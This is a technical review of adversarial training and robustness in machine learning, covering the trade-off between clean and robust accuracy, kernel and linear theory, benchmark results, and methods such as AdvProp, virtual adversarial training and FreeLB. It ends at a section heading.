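Most regularisers have a strength that practitioners must choose. For the lasso, the best strength λ depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which is usually unknown, so practitioners use cross-validation. They hold back part of the data in turn, train on the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value whose models best predict the held-back data.

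Adversarial training needs less information because of the middle term in the expanded formula, 2ε|r|·‖w‖*. Noisier outcomes leave larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for L-infinity training in the linear case. The budget it requires stays the same when the noise doubles, whereas the lasso's λ must double. When they predicted a trait of wheat plants from genetic data, a budget chosen without knowing the noise did about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

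Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended this to kernel models, which can fit curves. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and the model predicts a new outcome from the similarities between the new input and the training inputs. Mathematically, this is a linear model f applied to a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from the input. If the attacker perturbs those features instead of the input, the exact formula holds again:

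(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²

Here ‖f‖ measures the size of the function, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Every change to the input moves the features, but many changes to the features correspond to no possible input, so the formula gives an upper limit on the damage from any input perturbation that moves the features by at most ε. The training algorithm solves a sequence of kernel ridge regressions, which penalise ‖f‖², and reweights the examples after each one. It usually takes only a few rounds.

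In the theory, the recommended budget is proportional to 1/√n. With this budget, the error bound is of order σR/√n, where σ is the size of the noise and R is the size of the true function. Kernel ridge regression can match this, but only if λ is set in proportion to σ/R. If λ is chosen without using that ratio, the bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times larger when σ is a tenth of R. Both bounds measure error at the training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues expect similar rates for new inputs but have not proved them.

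On several regression benchmarks, adversarial kernel training with this default budget matched or outperformed kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated λ. The experiments still used cross-validation to choose the kernel width, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The table gives results on the Abalone dataset, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from its measurements. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

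| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, 0.1 | L-infinity attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Perturbed inputs, L-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Perturbed features, default budget | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Perturbed features, budget of 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The default budget improved robustness without reducing accuracy on clean data. It also did better under attack than training on perturbed inputs, perhaps because the exact formula makes the problem easier to optimise. The larger fixed budget gave the best score under the L-infinity attack, but it shrank the function so much that the score on clean data fell by a third.

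## What robustness costs in accuracy on ordinary inputs

Most robust image classifiers do worse on ordinary test images than networks trained in the usual way, even though training against perturbations is a form of regularisation and should help on new data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this drop in accuracy for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the same L-infinity budget for training and testing.

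| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | 0.0% at 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Whether this loss is avoidable depends on whether it comes from the task itself, from a shortage of examples or from the training method.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

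With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift each of them by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which moves the average to −0.03y and makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature keeps its sign under any budget below 1, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

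Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other classifier can avoid this choice. If the budget is at least 2η, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the reliable feature and the weak features disagree. Suppose the reliable feature is +1 and the weak features point to −1. On clean data, this happens when the label is −1 and the reliable feature is wrong, which has a probability of 5%. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1, the reliable feature is right, and the attacker has reversed the weak features, which has a probability of 95%. The classifier can't distinguish these cases, so it must treat them the same way. Each additional error on clean data can therefore yield up to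 0.95/0.05 = 19 more correct answers under attack.

More data would not help, because the bound also holds for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Adversarial training finds the robust solution here. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average score but lets the attacker subtract ε, so training reduces that weight to zero.

People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that robustness lowers accuracy, since they recognise photographs accurately and small perturbations do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks. They suggest that the networks may do this by using fragile features that people ignore, in which case they would lose accuracy without those features.

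### Real classes lie far apart

In the toy task, an attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the same is true of photographs. For each training image, they found the nearest one in L-infinity distance with a different label. Their ImageNet subset groups animals into broad classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
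|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

They excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 images in SVHN. Test images were slightly further still from training images of other classes.

A ratio above 2 guarantees that some classifier is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. A perturbation shorter than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in these datasets. They add that the bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the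 budget is at least twice η, whereas real budgets are much smaller than the distances between classes.

The conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The theorem requires separation between all possible images of different classes, and Yang and colleagues accept that their samples do not establish this. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 also requires only that two images differ by 54 brightness steps in one of their 3,072 values. The toy task would pass the same test, even though robustness and accuracy provably conflict in it. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is about 70 times the budget of 0.06.

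Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a linear classifier learned from data is perfectly accurate on clean inputs. According to the paper, such facts do not justify concluding that a classifier that is both robust and accurate can be learned.

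Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that generalisation is the main difficulty. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, so it had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen. On test images, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%.

### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness can require far more training examples than accuracy. In the paper's model, the two classes are centred at θ and −θ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in every feature.

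Suppose there are 10,000 features, every value of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner can use a single labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing the signs if the label is −1. The weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel on a new random input, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker can make the errors add up instead, and shifting each feature by about 0.25 is enough to cancel a typical score. The required shift rises to 0.86 if the weights are the average of 25 such examples, and to 1 if they are the true centre, θ.

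In the general theorem, θ has length √d and σ is proportional to the fourth root of d. One training example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. For any fixed perturbation budget up to a small constant, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d to achieve robust accuracy. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples d, so it would about double the number of examples needed. The best classifier in this model is both accurate and robust, so the theorem does not itself imply a loss of clean accuracy.

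The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding the input to these values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy on them. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

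In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy. Suppose an outcome depends on two features with true weights (1, 0), and the training data don't constrain either weight. A learner that chooses the smallest weights consistent with its data picks (0, 0). Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples. If it adds one with inputs (1, 1) and outcome 1, the smallest consistent weights become (0.5, 0.5), which moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If ordinary inputs have a variance of 1 in the first feature and 10 in the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

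The added example was correct, but the data did not determine both weights, and the learner chose them badly. With enough data to determine both, the harm disappears. Similarly, Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training helped on small training sets and hurt on large ones. The effect of more data seems to depend on the task and the perturbation budget.

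The extra data need not have labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). An ordinary network labels a large set of new images, and a second network then trains adversarially on the old and new images together. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, this method achieves high robust accuracy with only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy requires.

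Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, a version of the method has clean error no higher than that of ordinary training and robust error equal to its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless outcomes, unlimited unlabelled data, and perturbations that never change the right answer. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with and without 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean, labelled images only | Clean, with unlabelled images | PGD, labelled images only | PGD, with unlabelled images |
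|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Accuracy improved on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, which a strict trade-off would not allow. But the new images also helped ordinary training, so PGD training still lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4.6 points, down from 7.9.

### Smooth fits need more parameters

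Networks may also be too small. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the fit goes beyond the noise level. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as the problem grows, therefore needs about nd parameters, although roughly n are enough for a fit that is not smooth. The theorem has four main assumptions:

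- The labels are partly random, so the inputs do not fully determine them.
- The inputs show concentration of measure, so that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.
- The parameters have limited size, and a small change to them changes the output only slightly.
- The Lipschitz constant uses L2 distances.

The proof is a counting argument. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over the inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

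CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With an effective dimension of 20, close to the earlier estimate for natural images of one class, the required number of parameters falls to one million. Bubeck and Sellke similarly estimated that ImageNet would require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

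*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for some distributions. The main theorem also uses squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extends such results to common classification losses.

The theorem does not apply to a network that avoids fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping does this, and that Rice and colleagues had already found it to help. The theorem therefore explains why a small network cannot fit every noisy training label smoothly, but it does not quantify the loss of clean accuracy.

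### The cost across 186 models

Papers on robust models usually omit the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. In July 2026, Bunzel supplied this figure for 184 of the 186 models in four RobustBench rankings. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are, on average, on clean images.

| Ranking | Models | Below a matched ordinary network | Exact matches only | Below the best ordinary model |
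|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The matched comparison is the fairest measure of how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. Only 90 of the 184 matches are exact. For the rest, Bunzel used a related architecture, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16. These substitutions probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is, since a larger ordinary network would tend to be more accurate. About a quarter of the models in the two larger CIFAR rankings also had extra training data.

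Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched ordinary network in accuracy on ordinary inputs, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in L2 and the other by 0.39 on ImageNet. By the same measure, the MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10 in L2 is a third, with a lead of 0.17 points. In both CIFAR-10 comparisons, the networks are only approximately matched. The ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with their original recipes, so the robust model's lead there could come from a better recipe.

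The models date from 2018 to 2024, and the averages include many early ones. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of the robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The ten CIFAR-10 models most robust against L-infinity perturbations average 93.7% clean accuracy, nearly six points below the best ordinary model.

### Attempts to narrow the gap

Some methods only exchange clean accuracy for accuracy under attack, or the reverse. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on half clean images and half images attacked at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but accuracy under attack fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. Adjusting the weight β in TRADES allows a similar exchange.

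Ordinary aids to generalisation can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES on SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and clean accuracy stayed more than seven points below that of ordinary training.

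Another approach is to combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one, which MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, does without further training. In Bunzel's comparison, it has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models for L-infinity, 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. A mixture can use the ordinary network's greater accuracy on clean images, but it has to prevent that network from deciding the label under attack. Mixing also cannot remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that lies in the data, as in the toy task, where the bound applies to every classifier, including mixtures.

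*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies training images close to the decision boundary, defined as those that an attack can make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Some earlier methods gave such images more weight in training, while others gave them less. Reducing the perturbations on these images to a tenth of the budget, or to zero, barely changed the network's final robustness, whereas weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced it. Using a suitable small perturbation on the images near the boundary improved clean accuracy.

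Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, such as a shifted and a cropped version, attacks both, and blends the results. Training penalises any difference between the network's prediction for this blend and the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies, which encourages the output to change gradually between the copies. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 related ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. If full-strength attacks near the boundary add little robustness, part of the usual loss of accuracy is avoidable.

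### Unequal losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, an average loss of 8 points could mean 8 points in every class, or 4 points in nine classes and 44 in the tenth. If some classes are rare, a model could misclassify almost every example of a rare class with little effect on the average. Yang and colleagues suggest that robust training should aim to preserve accuracy in each class.

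The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes one study in which adversarially trained models had uneven accuracy and robustness across classes, and adjusting the weight of each class during training reduced overall performance. Another study it describes found that adversarial training can introduce severe disparities between groups of data. A defender who wants to know how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust therefore needs the clean and robust accuracy of every class, which rankings based on overall averages do not provide.

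## When adversarial training improves accuracy on ordinary inputs

The models in robustness rankings must withstand fairly large perturbations, and nearly all of them lose clean accuracy. Some researchers have used adversarial training mainly to raise clean accuracy, and several report gains. These gains tend to appear when the perturbations are small, labelled data are scarce, or the test data differ from the training data. Random noise and ordinary data augmentation (training on altered copies, such as shifted or recoloured images) take less computation, so a gain from adversarial training matters most if it is larger than theirs.

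### Early gains on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean digits and digits altered by a single gradient-sign step. Its test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That difference is 10 images out of 10,000 and could easily be due to chance.

A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted under ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.782%, averaged over five runs, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method that used no adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if a model already underfits its training data, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

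### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced a version that needs no labels. The attacker looks for the perturbation r that most changes the network's own list of probabilities, p:

maximise D(p(x), p(x + r)) subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

D measures the difference between two lists. Training adds the largest D found to the ordinary loss, which pushes the decision boundary away from all the images, labelled or not, and into the gaps between clusters. TRADES later used the same kind of penalty as a defence.

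The gradient of D is zero at r = 0, so the attacker has to use curvature. For small r, D is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The attacker starts from a random direction d and computes the gradient of D a tiny distance along it, which gives a multiple of Hd. Multiplying by H stretches d most in the direction where D curves most.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and D has a curvature of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. The random direction (0.6, 0.8) gives D = 1.94 at length 1. Multiplying each component by its curvature and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.15), which raises D to 4.41, close to the maximum of 4.5. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) found in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that one such multiplication was enough in practice, so the method takes at most three times the computation of ordinary training.

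They also trained networks with the same penalty on random directions, to measure how much the search for the worst direction adds. The table gives test error. The networks in the last three rows also trained on unlabelled images.

| Task | Ordinary training | Random directions | Worst directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
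| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

When training used all the labels, random directions gave 57% of the improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. Searching for the worst direction prevented more errors when labels were scarce.

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) gave each method the same network and 1,000 tuning trials. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, virtual adversarial training had an error of 13.86%, compared with 20.26% for training on the labelled images alone and 15.87% for the best method without an adversarial search. On SVHN, the two methods that used unlabelled images had nearly equal errors (5.63% and 5.65%). However, pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images gave an error of 12.09%, lower than that of any method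 that used the unlabelled images.

Stronger augmentation then outperformed the adversarial method. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) replaced adversarial noise with random combinations of ordinary image edits. With the same network, this beat virtual adversarial training at every number of labels tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and its error with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels was 4.32%. The paper attributes the improvement to edited images being varied and realistic, whereas adversarial noise contains fine patterns that real photographs lack. The new method also included other refinements, such as ignoring images that the network classified with low confidence, so the edits may not account for the whole difference.

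### AdvProp and separate normalisation

On ImageNet, adversarial training usually lowered clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation was part of the cause. It rescales each value using that value's mean and variance over the current batch of images. If a value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch gives a mean of 1, which is wrong for both.

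Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation statistics. The network normalises clean images with the main set and attacked images with an auxiliary set, and all other layers are shared. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. At test time the network uses only the main set.

The table compares AdvProp with the older approach of normalising clean and attacked images with one shared set of statistics. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the figures are accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

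| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed, one set | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

With separate statistics, the ResNets gained accuracy instead of losing it, but EfficientNet-B7, a large and more accurate network, gained almost as much without them. Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they used weaker networks and budgets of 16/255. The best budget also depended on network size. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of its family, reached 77.6% with a budget of 1/255 but only 77.1% with 4/255, while B7 did slightly better with the larger budget.

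AdvProp compares well with ordinary augmentation in large networks. Xie and colleagues started with simple image processing and added AutoAugment (a set of image edits chosen by automated search), AdvProp, or both. On the large B7 network, AutoAugment added 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, AdvProp 0.9, and the combination 1.2. On the small B0 network, AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points, while AdvProp and the combination each added 0.3, although a weaker attack might have helped.

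The extra computation complicates the comparison with ordinary training. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reproduced the gain on ResNet-50, from 76.2% to 77.0%, but training took seven times as much computation. Training with a single-step attack reached 77.5% with three times the computation. When they cut the original method from 105 passes through the data to 15, to match the computation of ordinary training, accuracy fell to 66.8%.

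Their own version attacks only a small share of the images and reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights. It reached 76.5%, a gain of 0.3 points, with the same compute as ordinary training. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary network trained for three or seven times as long, so it's unclear how much of the larger gains would have come from longer training alone.

### Perturbed word vectors

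Language models convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbed these numbers while fine-tuning pretrained models on labelled tasks. Unlike a perturbed image, which someone could submit, a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no word, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce it. Zhu and colleagues wanted the regularising effect, and they avoided substituting real words because this can change a sentence's meaning in ways that are hard to check automatically.

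FreeLB takes several gradient steps on the perturbation. Each step's backward pass also gives the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the weights once, which amounts to training on several perturbed copies of each sentence.

On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains were largest on some of the tasks with fewer training examples. With RoBERTa-large, the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical (8,500 training examples) rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another (393,000 training examples), accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 90.6%.

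*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty from virtual adversarial training to embeddings and added a second penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a running average of its earlier versions. Together, the two penalties raised BERT-base's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a similar task with far fewer examples.

Later work suggests that the perturbations may not need to be adversarial. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) replaces SMART's search for the worst perturbation with random noise. It reports matching or exceeding FreeLB and SMART on many tasks, with less computation. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) also favours random noise, arguing that it is closer to the variation in real data.

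A small comparison from July 2026 suggests the same. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports the same score, 57.53, with FreeLB as with a less compute-intensive penalty on inconsistent outputs, in a contest on separating an argument's logical validity from its content. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

### Perturbations that stay realistic

Ordinary augmentation produces images like those the network might really meet. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) gave adversarial examples the same property. They built a dataset of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter by known amounts. An attacker could then change these amounts instead of the pixels, so every result was another realistic letter. For real datasets, they let the attacker change the settings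 of an image generator. They trained a separate generator for each class, which was meant to keep the correct label the same.

By contrast, when Stutz and colleagues took a letter altered by a standard pixel attack and looked for the closest realistic letter, they almost always got the original back. The attack had therefore moved the picture almost straight out of the set of realistic images.

They then trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. The success rate of the realistic attacks fell as test error fell, while that of pixel attacks on ordinarily trained networks hardly changed. A realistic image that fools the network is an ordinary generalisation error because it could have been in the test set, whereas an image with adversarial noise almost never would be.

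Training on the realistic attacks improved clean accuracy, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on datasets where the generators were less accurate, and it largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Letting the attacker choose the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST and improved accuracy more than applying the same transformations at random. This is the clearest case of an adversarial search outperforming the equivalent random augmentation, though the images are small and simple.

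Pixel attacks made learning harder because the network had to learn to ignore noise patterns as well as recognise the letters. With 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, adversarial training reached the same clean accuracy as ordinary training.

Stutz and colleagues also object to the toy task in which Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict. They argue that the attacker in this task can change the true label, meaning that the altered input is more likely to come from the other class. This is correct for the example with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, where reversing the weak features outweighs the evidence from the single reliable one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust to perturbations that preserve the true label.

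### New tasks and new recording conditions

The gains are larger when the test data differ from the training data. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.7 points on the standard ImageNet test, but by 7.0 points (from 37.7% to 44.7%) on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult natural photographs. On images with altered textures, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

Salman and colleagues (2020) studied transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for another task. Their adversarially trained ImageNet networks were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, but often did better after transfer to other image datasets. This was true both when they trained only a new last layer and when they retrained the whole network. The best perturbation budget varied between datasets, so anyone using the method may have to try networks trained with different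 budgets.

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested networks under a large natural difference between training and test data. The networks learned from recordings that each focused on one bird, then had to identify species in continuous recordings from fixed microphones in seven places, with background noise and overlapping calls. They processed each recording as a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. Adversarial training used TRADES with single-step attacks on the spectrogram, and the ordinarily trained baseline used the same data augmentation.

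Heinrich and colleagues tested models on seven datasets and chose the perturbation budget on an eighth. They measured average precision for each species, which is 1 if a model ranks every recording that contains the species above every recording that does not, and took the mean over species. With adversarial training, the average score over the seven test sets rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned examples. AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on PER, a set of noisy recordings, but gained nothing on the dataset where its ordinary version already scored 0.68. ConvNeXt got slightly worse on one dataset.

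They also estimated how far each test set differed from its training data. Gains tended to be larger where the difference was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for these attacks and 0.75 for a variant that attacked the networks' internal features. With only seven datasets, even the higher correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The study can't attribute the gain to perturbed inputs alone, because its training method also perturbed the networks' weights.

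### Perturbing the weights

Weight perturbations can raise clean accuracy without any attack on the input. Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation for this purpose in 2020. It looks for weights w whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

minimise over w the [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ]

Here v is a change to the weights and ρ limits its length. Each update computes two gradients. The first gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the method moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction. It then computes the second gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights. The objective has the same form as that of adversarial training, but it favours flat minima of the loss as a function of the weights, whereas adversarial training flattens the loss as a function of the input.

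Perturbing an image has the same effect on the first layer's output as a certain change to that layer's weights. If the layer multiplies an image x by a weight matrix W, adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the result by Wδ. Changing the weights by V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂² has the same effect on that image, because Vx = Wδ. A network that tolerated every small change to its first-layer weights on every image would therefore also tolerate some small changes to the pixels.

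Sharpness-aware minimisation protects networks much less than adversarial training does, because it looks for one change to the weights that raises the average loss over a batch, while an attacker can tailor a perturbation to each image. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that using the method alone made networks more robust than ordinary training did, without lowering clean accuracy. They describe it as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training, with perturbations that are in effect weaker.

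## Robustness as a measure of reliability and of likeness to human vision

Few classifiers ever face an attacker who computes gradients, but in their 2019 guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues give two reasons besides security to want robustness. The first is worst-case testing. An attack searches for rare failures that random trials would miss, so if a strong attack can't find one, one is unlikely to occur by chance. The second is comparison with people. Networks match human accuracy on some image benchmarks, yet a small perturbation can make them less accurate than random guessing. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

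### The case against small-norm attacks

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed roughly the same attacker, who may change a randomly chosen image only within a small norm budget. They looked for a real system where attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing case. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will put up with it, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

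An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. A model that resists small changes may also fail against large, obvious ones. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of MNIST images, leaving each digit readable, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust network fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six tries.

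Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself, arguing that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on the conditions of use, including how often an attacker is present. For example, in the small CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues, training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points and raised accuracy under attack by 41.9 points. The robust network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if attacks make up more than about 23% of its inputs.

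Gilmer and colleagues exempt work with other motives from their criticism, and suggest presenting small-norm defences as contributions to machine learning in general. Some of the criticism applies to that work too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on those attacks, and they did not seem to carry over. A worst-case test also covers only accidental changes within its budget, which usually excludes even a one-pixel shift of the picture. Its value for reliability therefore depends on whether robustness extends beyond that budget in practice.

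### Random noise and the nearest error

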